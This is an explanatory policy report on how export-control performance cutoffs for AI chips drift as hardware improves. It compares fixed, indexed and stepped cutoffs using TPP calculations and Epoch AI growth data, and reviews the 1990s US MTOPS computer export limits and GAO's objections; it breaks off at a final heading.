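# Fixed and indexed performance cutoffs for AI chips as hardware improves

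## What a performance cutoff is and how it can change

AI chips are processors designed for the very large amounts of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted their export to China, and some members of Congress now want exported chips to carry safeguards that show where they end up. Either kind of rule must specify which chips it covers. Rules usually do this with a performance cutoff, which is the level of computing performance at or above which a chip falls under the rule. Chips get faster every year, but the cutoff stays the same unless someone changes it or the rule includes a method for adjusting it.

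A cutoff is necessary because most chips pose no concern. The processor in a car or a cash register will never train a large AI model, and a rule that covered it would make its maker spend time and money for no benefit. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency in the US Commerce Department that writes export controls, received this complaint about its first AI chip rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) cites one commenter's estimate that the rules affected tens of millions of items, each of which needed marking, analysis or other handling. The estimate included components, software and technology as well as chips, and it may be too high because the commenter had to bear the cost of complying. According to another comment in the same document, firms that cannot tell whether a rule applies to them "over-comply" and hold back legitimate trade.

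A law journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, makes a similar case for thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. Such a threshold is objective, developers can estimate in advance whether they will cross it, and it spares small companies and academic researchers. The article treats the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and argues that it needs a mechanism for updating. Most of this also applies to chips, as does the main weakness, since a chip's performance figure doesn't account for who buys it.

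### Limiting sales and requiring features

Lawmakers use cutoffs to limit sales and to require governance features. An exporter needs a licence to sell chips above the cutoff, or may not sell them to certain countries at all. Governance features are functions in a chip or its firmware that help enforce a rule. The usual example is location verification, in which the chip exchanges timed signals with servers at known places, and the delay shows roughly how far from them the chip can be.

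Both purposes appear in bills that Congress has been working into its annual defence bill, according to a July report (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The AI OVERWATCH Act would limit sales by keeping chips at the level of NVIDIA's recent Blackwell generation out of China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Chip Security Act would require safeguards on chips that exporters may lawfully sell. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, covered chips sent abroad must have a "chip security mechanism" that helps to show whether someone has diverted them illegally (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). This term is broader than "governance feature" because it also includes periodic audits at the buyer's site.

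If the cutoff for a sales limit is set too low, manufacturers lose customers for ordinary products. They can still sell those products under a feature requirement whose cutoff is too low, but they must design, test and maintain the feature in them even though the products raise no concern.

### How US rules measure a chip

The US measure is total processing performance, or TPP. The full definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

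TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length puts the two on a common scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that performs 300 trillion at 16 bits both have a TPP of 4,800.

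NVIDIA's H200, for example, has a TPP of about 15,832. NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero and so doubles its nominal speed. TPP counts only dense operations, where the chip skips nothing, which halves the figure to 989.5 trillion. This figure already counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, so multiplying it by the bit length of 16 gives the TPP. The 8-bit figure gives the same result.

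Where a chip supports several bit lengths, the highest TPP counts. At 64 bits, the precision that much scientific computing needs, the H200 performs 67 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of only 4,288. If manufacturers could choose the bit length, they could use this figure to keep the H200, one of the best-known AI chips, below the 4,800 at which the main US control begins. TPP can also differ between versions of a chip with similar names, and the H200 NVL, a lower-power version for air-cooled servers, has a TPP of about 13,368 under this rule.

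The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the applicable area in square millimetres of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern manufacturing processes, count towards the area. The density measure is meant to stop designers from avoiding the control by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit, which a buyer could wire together again. Splitting lowers the TPP of each piece but leaves its density about the same. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 250 square millimetres has a density of 8, which falls under the strictest part of the US control. With the same TPP and an area of 800 square millimetres, the density is 2.5, too low for any part of the control to apply.

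Neither measure accounts for memory, which matters a great deal for running models. NVIDIA advertises the H200 as running some language models up to twice as fast as its predecessor, the H100, and credits the H200's larger and faster memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that opened a path for H200 sales to China, accordingly limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

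### How a line goes wrong in either direction

Suppose the best chip on sale has a TPP of 16,000 and a good gaming card has 2,000. One country adopts a fixed cutoff of 4,800. Another adopts a cutoff at 30 percent of the best chip on sale, which today is also 4,800. The two rules cover the same products. Then all new chips double in performance, and double again. (The figures are invented; real chips do not improve so evenly.)

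| Chip on the market after two doublings | TPP | Fixed cutoff (4,800) | Cutoff at 30% of the best chip (now 19,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New best chip | 64,000 | Covered | Covered |
| The earlier best chip | 16,000 | Covered | Free |
| New gaming card | 8,000 | Covered | Free |

The fixed cutoff now covers the gaming card, an ordinary product that the rule's makers never had in mind. If nobody amends the rule, it will cover cheaper and cheaper hardware, and the agency will spend more of its time on licences that hardly matter. The indexed cutoff has avoided this, but it no longer covers the chip that was the best in the world when the rule began, even though that chip is as fast as it was when lawmakers thought it dangerous enough to control.

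How much the release matters depends on the rule's purpose. If the concern is frontier training, meaning the training of the models that use the most computation at the time, an older chip matters less as those models require more computation. If the concern is what a given amount of computation can do, for instance in weapons design, the chip's age is irrelevant. Older chips can also be combined to match the total performance of newer ones. The latest US rule, of November 2026, counts performance across a whole data centre and applies when more than 12,000,000 TPP in total serves companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). About 758 H200s exceed that total, as would three times as many chips with a third of the H200's TPP, though they would use more power and space.

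### Ways to write the line

The simplest design is a fixed cutoff, a number that stays the same until someone amends the rule. The main US control uses fixed cutoffs, covering data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. These figures are the same in the 2023 and 2025 texts.

Lawmakers can require scheduled reviews of a cutoff or set a date for it to expire. Under a scheduled review, an agency must reconsider the cutoff at set intervals, such as every year, but may leave it unchanged. Under a sunset clause, a rule lapses on a set date unless someone renews it, whereas a rule without one stays in force if no one acts. A small example is an amendment in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November 2023 and ran only until 1 January 2026.

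An indexed cutoff changes with something outside the rule. A frontier-indexed cutoff is a share of the performance of the best chip currently sold, like the 30 percent cutoff in the table. A rival-indexed cutoff depends on what a rival country can produce itself. The reasoning is that withholding a chip achieves little once the rival makes one as good. The SCALE Act, a US bill, would tie an annual limit to Chinese production. The two kinds of cutoff can become very different. If the best American chips double in speed and Chinese chips don't improve, the frontier-indexed cutoff doubles while the rival-indexed cutoff stays the same.

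With a stepped cutoff, the drafters write the future values and their dates into the rule at the start. Under US rules, chip factories must presume that an advanced chip falls under the export control, and one way to rebut the presumption is to show that the chip has a low transistor count. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 text, the ceiling is 30 billion transistors, and for chips without high-bandwidth memory it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The agency can still change the rule after publishing a schedule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cut back the ways to rebut the presumption for designers in certain countries before the first scheduled increase.

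A cutoff can also depend on when a chip was first sold. In its January 2026 rule on the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below certain performance limits. The rule's summary limits this change to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Read literally, this excludes newer chips from case-by-case review, even those weaker than the H200. The rule also shows that cutoff designs can be used together, since it combines the date condition with a fixed TPP ceiling of 21,000.

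### Four questions to ask of any cutoff

On paper, most of these designs sound reasonable. The differences come out after a few years in force, and four questions bring them to light:

1. What did the line cover after some years?
2. Who had to act to move it?
3. What evidence did moving it require?
4. How much notice did manufacturers have?

The table above helps show why coverage has to be checked against the current market. An agency can usually amend its own rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute. A cutoff set by formula can change without a new decision, though someone still has to calculate and publish the new number.

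Evidence is easier to get for a frontier-indexed line than for a rival-indexed one. For a frontier-indexed line, datasheets provide much of the evidence, since US rules take a chip's speed to be the highest figure its manufacturer claims. A rival-indexed line requires knowledge of what foreign factories can make, and in what quantity, which the rival has strong reasons to hide or exaggerate. The US government does not always trust datasheets, even for its own companies' products. Under the H200 rule, an independent American laboratory must confirm the performance of each shipment before export, although it may test a sample.

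Regulators and manufacturers disagree most openly about how much notice to give before new rules take effect. A chip takes years to design, and companies that commented on the October 2022 controls asked for longer delays. The Bureau of Industry and Security agreed that delay reduces confusion, but replied that six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. It settled on 30 days for most of the 2023 rule. The H200 rule and the November 2026 rule both took effect on the day of publication.

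The stockpiling argument is strong when a government tightens a sales limit but weaker when it loosens one, because buyers have little reason to rush to buy chips that will soon be easier to get. For governance features, some delay is unavoidable because manufacturers need time to build them. The March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose its first requirement. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, considers even that far too long and wants the department to act well before the deadline.

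## How fast AI chips improve and how long they are used for frontier training

A fixed cutoff starts to cover ordinary products sooner if those products improve quickly, and a frontier-indexed cutoff releases a former flagship sooner if the best chips do. Most of the public evidence on both rates comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps data on more than 180 AI chips, mostly from manufacturers' datasheets. The speeds are therefore theoretical peaks, which real programs rarely reach, but this matters less here because TPP is also a peak figure.

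### Performance per chip

The most often quoted figure is that AI chip speed doubles every 2.3 years. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that speed at 16 bits grew 36 percent a year, with a similar trend at 32 bits. The 2.3-year figure goes back to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, which used data on 47 AI chips and, like TPP, counted only dense operations.

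This trend probably understates how fast TPP grows, because it leaves out the gains from tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. NVIDIA's data-centre chips have had them since 2017. Epoch AI plots tensor-core speeds as a separate series, and Rahman mentions them as an improvement on top of the 36 percent. NVIDIA's V100 of 2017 performs about 31 trillion 16-bit operations per second without its tensor cores and about 120 trillion with them, and the US rule counts the higher figure.

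Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a newer and faster estimate. It puts growth in performance per chip at roughly 1.6 times a year since 2015, doubling about every year and a half. Some of that growth came from AI developers moving from 32-bit arithmetic to 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch sees little or no room to go further. The end of that trend should slow growth in raw speed more than growth in TPP, which already adjusts for bit length.

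### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI also estimated performance per dollar for each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, dividing the total TPP of all the chips sold by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. The data covers 24 types of chip from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese companies Huawei and Cambricon. A trend line through the twelve quarters shows performance per dollar growing about 49 percent a year (90 percent confidence interval 36 to 66 percent), or doubling every 1.7 years.

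Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. An agency that had planned a cutoff around the first eighteen months of data would have greatly underestimated later growth. The average is also weighted towards NVIDIA, which received most of the spending and charges a high margin. For Google and Amazon, which make chips mainly for their own data centres, Epoch used what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, which makes their chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

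At these average rates, 4,800 TPP, the fixed cutoff in the main US control, cost about $8,600 in early 2023 and about $3,400 in late 2025.

### How long developers train frontier models on a chip

A frontier-indexed cutoff is easiest to defend if the chips it stops covering no longer matter for frontier training. In March 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long chips remain in use for that purpose. It defined a chip's frontier lifespan as the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. A model counted as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. After Epoch matched models to hardware, the dataset included 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs.

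Some of these chips were still in use, so their full lifespans were not yet known. Epoch therefore dropped any design used to train a frontier model published in the previous seven months, because 95 percent of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same recent chip were seven months or less. Twelve designs remained, five of them dating from the V100 or later. Those five had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. The seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years. Epoch gives more weight to the newer group because industrial-scale training began with it. Developers trained an average of 9.3 frontier models on each newer design, compared with 2.1 on each older one.

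The median comes from a very small sample of five chips and is just the lifespan of the middle one. Excluding chips still in use probably makes the figure too low. NVIDIA released the H100 in September 2022, so it could have entered the sample only if developers had stopped training frontier models on it within about two years. Using publication dates raises the figure, since a model usually comes out weeks or months after its training ends.

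Epoch also had incomplete records and could identify the chips used for only 64 of 88 frontier models. It determined that 15 of the other 24 could not affect the result, which left nine that might. Epoch does not explain why it counts 88 frontier models here and 149 earlier in the study, but its averages per chip fit 88 better.

Epoch excludes consumer chips, such as NVIDIA's gaming cards, because it considers them less relevant to the large training runs it expects in future. That is reasonable for a study of frontier training, but a regulator cannot use the resulting lifespans to learn about the ordinary products that a fixed cutoff may eventually cover.

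Other estimates are shorter. When Epoch included all notable models rather than only the ten largest, the median for nine chip designs from the V100 on fell to 2.1 years, with a range of 0.3 to 6.5, because this group includes unpopular chips that developers soon abandoned. Technology experts interviewed for CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) estimated that AI chips can train large language models for between 18 months and three years. They may have meant the time until a chip stops being a sensible choice, whereas Epoch measures the time until its last known use.

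### Two formulas for the drift

Suppose that performance grows by a factor g each year, so that growth of 35 percent means g = 1.35. Take a class of ordinary chips with performance p today and a fixed cutoff L above it. After t years, new chips in the class have a performance of p × g^t. They reach the cutoff when this equals L, which gives:

t = ln(L/p) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm.

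Under a frontier-indexed cutoff, the chip stays the same and the line moves. A flagship is released with performance F, the best on the market. The cutoff is a share f of the frontier, so after t years it stands at f × F × g^t. It catches up with the old flagship when f × g^t = 1:

t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

The formula no longer includes F, so how long a flagship stays covered depends on the share and the growth rate, and a very powerful chip stays covered no longer than a modest one.

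With a doubling every 2.3 years, g is about 1.35. A class of chips with a TPP of 600 takes three doublings, or 6.9 years, to reach 4,800. A cutoff at 50 percent of the frontier releases a flagship after one doubling, or 2.3 years, and a cutoff at 10 percent releases it after about 7.6 years. To keep a flagship covered for the median frontier lifespan (t = 3.9 years), the share f must be about 31 percent or lower. To keep it covered for the longest lifespan in Epoch's sample, 4.5 years, f must be about 26 percent or lower.

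### The same calculation with the TPP of flagship chips

A cutoff written in TPP will follow the TPP of actual flagship chips, which may not match the trend across many kinds of hardware. NVIDIA's main data-centre chips since 2020 allow a rough check. The third column shows what their TPP would be if only 16-bit speed counted.

| Chip | Release | 16-bit speed × 16 | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
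| H100 | September 2022 | 15,800 | 15,800 |
| B200 | March 2024 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| Rubin | About September 2026 | 64,000 | 140,000 |

The first three dates come from Epoch. For the last date, NVIDIA reported on 17 November 2026 that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin chips, had shipped. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* places the start of shipments in NVIDIA's third fiscal quarter, which ended on 25 October.

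Rubin has a TPP of 140,000. Its dense 4-bit speed is 35,000 trillion operations per second, and TPP multiplies the number of trillions by the bit length. NVIDIA's specification page also lists 50,000 trillion at 4 bits, but this is a sparse figure and does not count. The dense 8-bit speed of 17,500 trillion gives the same TPP, but the 16-bit speed of 4,000 trillion gives only 64,000. On the earlier chips, all these formats gave the same TPP. NVIDIA has improved 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic much more than 16-bit arithmetic in this generation, and a rule that uses the highest result counts the whole gain.

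From the A100 to Rubin, TPP rose 28-fold in about 6.3 years. It grew 69 percent a year, doubling every 1.32 years. Performance at 16 bits alone grew 50 percent a year, doubling every 1.72 years. These rates are calculated from only the first and last chips. Growth between neighbouring chips depends a lot on which dates one uses, because Epoch dates the B200 to March 2024 but records the first Blackwell sales only in the last quarter of that year.

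| | Doubling every 2.3 years | 16-bit speed only (1.72 years) | TPP (1.32 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class at TPP 600 reaches 4,800 | 6.9 years | 5.2 years | 4.0 years |
| A 50% cutoff releases a flagship | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years |
| A 10% cutoff releases a flagship | 7.6 years | 5.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Highest share that covers 3.9 years | 31% | 21% | 13% |
| Highest share that covers 4.5 years | 26% | 16% | 9% |

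How long a cutoff covers a chip depends heavily on the growth rate used. A legislator who relied on the 2.3-year figure might set the cutoff at 30 percent and expect it to cover a flagship for four years. At the growth rate of flagship TPP, the same cutoff would stop covering the chip after about 2.3 years, which is the shortest frontier lifespan in Epoch's sample.

The last column of the table's top row is less convincing, because Epoch's hardware data suggests that ordinary chips improve more slowly than flagships. NVIDIA's RTX 2080 Ti gaming card of September 2018 has a TPP of about 1,760, and the RTX 4090 of September 2022 has about 5,280. TPP therefore tripled in four years, which is a doubling every 2.5 years. Small server cards improved even more slowly. The T4 of 2018 has a TPP of about 1,040 and the L4 of 2023 has about 1,920, a doubling roughly every five years. Two pairs of products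 are thin evidence, but they suggest using different values of g in the two formulas. The 2.3-year doubling is a fair guess for gaming cards approaching a fixed cutoff, while a frontier-indexed cutoff will rise with the flagships.

In practice, the top chip's performance also rises in jumps. Suppose a cutoff set at 30 percent of the top chip's TPP had been in force since 2020 and only NVIDIA's chips had counted. The H100 would have raised the cutoff to about 4,750, just below the A100's TPP, so the A100 would have stayed covered until the B200 arrived, 3.8 years after the A100's own release. The H100 would have stayed covered for 2.9 years, until the release of the B300, with a TPP of 54,000, in August 2025. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16 bits and gained its higher TPP from 4-bit arithmetic, so the H100 would have lost coverage because of a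 change that did not speed up 16-bit training.

The dates change again if other manufacturers' chips count. AMD's MI300X, released in December 2023, has a TPP of about 20,800, well above the H100's. If it set the frontier, the A100 would have fallen below the cutoff three months earlier. A frontier-indexed rule therefore has to specify whose chips set the frontier, and whether a chip counts from its announcement or its first sale. Even then, a company that starts designing a chip today can only guess what the cutoff will be when the chip goes on sale.

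### Old chips in large numbers and in other uses

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. It has grown much faster than chip performance because developers also use more chips and train for longer. On that trend, a frontier model published at the end of a chip's frontier lifespan, 3.9 years after the chip's release, takes about 530 times as much computation as one published when the chip came out. Developers could still use the chip to train the earlier model.

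Buyers could also make up for older chips by using more of them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months, and the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips. Going by TPP alone, a buyer needs about 8,800 H100s or 28,000 A100s to match 1,000 Rubins. This understates how many older chips are needed, because larger numbers of chips have to pass more data between them. Older chips also use more electricity for the same work. Epoch estimates that the B200 does roughly three times as much computation per watt as the A100. These drawbacks may deter a company that can buy the newest chips, but they matter less to a buyer who has no legal way to get them.

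A limit on total performance, like the one in the US rule of November 2026, deals with this problem, but if the limit stays fixed, it will cover smaller and smaller installations as chips improve. It takes about 2,400 A100s to exceed 12,000,000 TPP, but only 86 Rubins.

Frontier lifespan also leaves out every use other than frontier training. The largest of these is inference, running a finished model to answer queries or do tasks. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2025) argued that a larger number of older chips can often replace the latest hardware for inference, and said that Google was running seven- to eight-year-old chips at full capacity. According to the blogger Sean Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. Both companies rent out computing power and benefit if people believe that chips last, but these statements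 fit what CNN's experts expected, that chips would do several more years of lighter work after training.

Chips are also used longer for smaller training projects. Epoch AI counts 85 notable models trained on the A100 and 68 on the V100, far more than the handful of frontier models per chip in the lifespan study.

For inference, TPP can also exaggerate how far an old chip lags. Memory improves more slowly than arithmetic performance. Epoch AI estimates that memory capacity doubles about every four years and bandwidth about every 4.1 years. The H200 has about 11 percent of Rubin's TPP but roughly half its memory capacity, 141 gigabytes against 288. Any frontier-indexed cutoff above 11 percent of the best chip's TPP would exempt the H200 today, although it can hold models about half as large as the best chip can.

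Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes an index, published in November 2026, that rates chips for inference by their arithmetic speed, their memory and the links between them. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. New systems seem to outperform old ones at running agents by more than their operations per second would suggest, so an old flagship chip may be close to the frontier for some inference tasks and far behind it for others.

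## The US limits on computer exports, 1994 to 2006

The United States used a fixed performance cutoff to keep fast computers out of foreign weapons programmes. Ordinary hardware kept catching up with it, and presidents changed the limits seven times between 1993 and January 2002. In 2006 the government replaced both the cutoff and the unit used to measure performance. From late 1997 the law required the White House to justify each increase in writing, and Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), now the Government Accountability Office, checked those justifications. Most GAO reports on the subject are titled *Export Controls*, so this section identifies them by year.

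### The limit and the machines it caught

The US set its limits in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, which the Commerce Department began using in 1991. Like TPP, MTOPS measures theoretical peak performance. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces the limit back to 1992, when exporting any computer above 195 MTOPS required a licence. The department raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994.

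In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed no licence for tier 1, mostly Western Europe and Japan, and could sell almost nothing to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and North Korea. Tier 2, which included South Korea and Brazil, had a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Most of the later argument concerned tier 3, about 50 countries including China, Russia, India and Israel. Exporters to these countries needed a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for buyers whose work was military or related to weapons of mass destruction, and above 7,000 MTOPS for all other buyers.

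The table lists the general limit up to 1994 and the tier 3 limits after that, along with hardware that later approached or exceeded each limit.

| Decision | Limit (MTOPS) | Hardware that caught up with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | PC with a 350 MHz Pentium II, 1998: 408 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 733 MHz Pentium III chip, October 1999: 1,710 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military; 7,000 civilian | Motorola G4 chip, October 1999: 2,469; server with eight Pentium III Xeons, 1999: 8,983 |
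| July 1999 | 6,500 military; 12,300 civilian | New desktops, 2004: 6,000 to 12,000 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military; 20,000 civilian | Four-processor computer, forecast for late 2000: about 24,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | Clusters of ordinary parts, by 1999: about 70,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Server with 32 Itanium chips, 2002: about 190,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same server |

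The civilian limit rose 27-fold in the six years from January 1996, doubling about every 15 months. The TPP of NVIDIA's flagship chips has grown at close to that rate since 2020. The government kept the civilian limit at 7,000 for the first three and a half years, then raised it five times in the next two and a half.

The G4 in the table was the processor in Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop that the US government is often said to have treated as a supercomputer. That is only partly true. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists the 400 MHz version of the chip at 2,469 MTOPS and AMD's rival Athlon at 2,130, so both exceeded the lower of the two tier 3 limits. An exporter could still ship either chip to Western Europe or Japan without a licence. For a civilian buyer in China, the exporter had to notify the Commerce Department and wait ten days to see whether any agency objected. The exporter needed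 a licence from the start only if the buyer was military or weapons-related. In July 1999, President Clinton announced that the lower limit would rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS, but a waiting period introduced by Congress meant that the change could not take effect until January 2000. Until then, the old limit still applied to the Power Mac G4.

Processors sold on their own had a separate limit. In 1999 exporters could send chips of up to 1,900 MTOPS to civilian buyers in China and Russia without a licence. By May 2000 the limit was 3,500 MTOPS, according to *Export Controls* (Johnson 2000), GAO's testimony to a Senate committee. In January 2003 the Bush administration dropped the performance limit on general-purpose processors for all but a few countries, mainly those it listed as sponsors of terrorism. It instead required a licence for exports to military buyers or for military uses in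 countries such as China and Russia.

### How the government chose the numbers

The reasoning behind the 1996 limits came largely from *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart published it in November 1995. Goodman and Wolcott wrote about the subject again in 1998, with Patrick Homer.

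The Stanford method looks for a limit between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance of the fastest machines that governments can no longer control. A limit below it costs exporters time and money but stops few buyers. The upper bound is the performance that the most demanding military uses need, since a limit above that protects none of them. If U is the uncontrollable level, M the most demanding military use and L the limit, a workable limit satisfies:

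U ≤ L < M

The rule can still protect military uses that need more than L, but no cutoff the government chooses can protect those that need less than U.

To estimate U, the researchers considered six properties of a computer: its power, how easily a user can upgrade it, its size, how many units have been sold, whether the makers sell directly or through resellers, and the price of the cheapest version. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) explains that they assumed a model became uncontrollable after two years on the open market, because by then the first buyers are replacing their machines and the maker may not know where the old ones go. By this reasoning, machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995, and machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. Many US military applications ran at about 7,000 MTOPS, or at 10,000 and above. A civilian limit of 7,000 therefore matched the expected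 lower bound and still restricted machines suited to the more demanding uses.

A given weapons calculation needed no more computing power in 2000 than in 1990. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, less than half the rating of the G4 chip. But the lower bound, the uncontrollable level, rises with every generation of processors, and it soon passed the computing power needed for many of the military uses that the researchers had listed. In July 1999 the White House told Congress that computers of every speed had significant military uses and that no limit could separate the harmless ones from the rest. Once the government accepted this, the upper bound no longer helped it choose a number, and it based the limit almost entirely on the lower bound.

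The limits then followed the manufacturers' product plans closely:

| Decision | Limit (MTOPS) | Machine behind the number | Forecast performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999, military | 6,500 | Four Pentium III Xeons, mid-2000 | 6,250 |
| July 1999, civilian | 12,300 | Eight Pentium III Xeons, mid-2000 | 12,251 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight next-generation processors, early 2001 | 26,000 |
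| January 2002 | 190,000 | 32 Itaniums, early 2002 | About 190,000 |

In practice, the United States indexed its limit to the mass market, although the president had to decide on each increase. Unlike a frontier-indexed cutoff, the limit followed the fastest product that officials expected would sell in large numbers, so most ordinary machines stayed below it.

Nobody had written the index down, however, so its terms were not fixed. Between July 1999 and January 2002 the civilian limit rose about 15-fold. Faster processors account for a factor of roughly four, and the other factor of four comes from changing the reference machine from a server with eight processors to one with 32. Under a published formula, the government would have had to defend the second change separately, because it was a decision about what counts as an ordinary computer.

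### GAO's objections to the evidence

In its 1998 report, GAO accepted that computers were improving quickly but found little evidence that the government had lost control of them. The Stanford researchers had offered no data showing that machines below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. They suggested only a vague threshold at which tracking becomes difficult, somewhere between 200 and several thousand units. They argued that the cost of control had become intolerable but did not estimate it. They had also agreed to assess how countries of concern could use fast computers, but discussed only American uses because the US government did not systematically collect the necessary information.

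The executive branch made no threat assessment of its own before it raised the limits, and officials could not explain to GAO why they had chosen 2,000 MTOPS as the limit for military buyers. If the study was right, that limit could not work because it was below the uncontrollable level.

GAO then looked for foreign suppliers and found few. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, and Japan and Germany had export controls of their own. Officials and observers put China's own machines at about 2,500 MTOPS and India's at about 2,000, and doubted that Russia had ever built anything faster than 2,000 MTOPS. China had announced a 13,000-MTOPS computer, but American officials could not confirm it. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign sources without restrictions.

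The Commerce Department replied that GAO was applying an outdated Cold War concept. It argued that buyers in a global market can get American computers through many channels, so the absence of a foreign manufacturer proves little. It added that many military calculations run well enough on slow machines, and that a computer alone does not improve a country's arms industry. The Defense Department said it had considered the security risks in 1995 and that the Stanford study was only one of its sources. GAO asked Commerce for the research behind its claims and received nothing beyond the Stanford study. Defense supplied no new documents to show how it had weighed the risks.

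Commerce had the stronger argument about what to measure, because a limit fails if resellers can evade it, whoever built the machine. But Commerce's definition makes the index partly circular. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected that the United States helps create foreign availability by exporting computers and parts. Each increase in the limit lets more machines leave without a licence, and those machines then count as evidence that the next increase is unavoidable. Recorded exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 in fiscal year 1995 to 3,330 in 1997, while approved licences fell from 395 to 42. GAO cautioned that the change in the rules may not explain all of this.

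### The justification and the waiting period

Some of the computers exported without a license reached foreign weapons and military research sites. An IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to illegal exports in 1998 and paid an $8.5 million fine after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. A Sun Microsystems computer was found at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha and was returned to the United States in November 1997. That month Congress put conditions on the export controls, which presidents had run by executive order since the Export Administration Act lapsed in 1994.

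The conditions formed part of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. Exporters had to notify the Commerce Department before they sent any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, State or Energy objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The President could raise the 2,000 figure only after sending Congress a report that covered:

1. how far other countries could supply computers between the old level and the new one;
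2. all potential military uses of computers at the new level;
3. the effect of those uses on US national security.

The new level took effect 180 days after Congress received the report, unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait before a new performance level took effect to 60 days. McLoughlin and Fergusson say the wait had been 120 days, but they also give 120 days as the notice period for removing a country from tier 3. The dates of the increases suggest that the earlier wait was 180 days. A notification level that the White House reported on 30 August 2000 took effect on 26 February 2001, 180 days later. The increase of 2 January 2002 took effect on 5 March, after 62 days.

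The six-month wait applied to changes in the notification level but not to every change in a licence limit. When President Clinton raised the licence limit to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, the change took effect at once. For the next six months, an exporter could send a 25,000-MTOPS computer to a buyer in China without a licence but still had to notify the government and wait ten days.

### Why the justifications fell short

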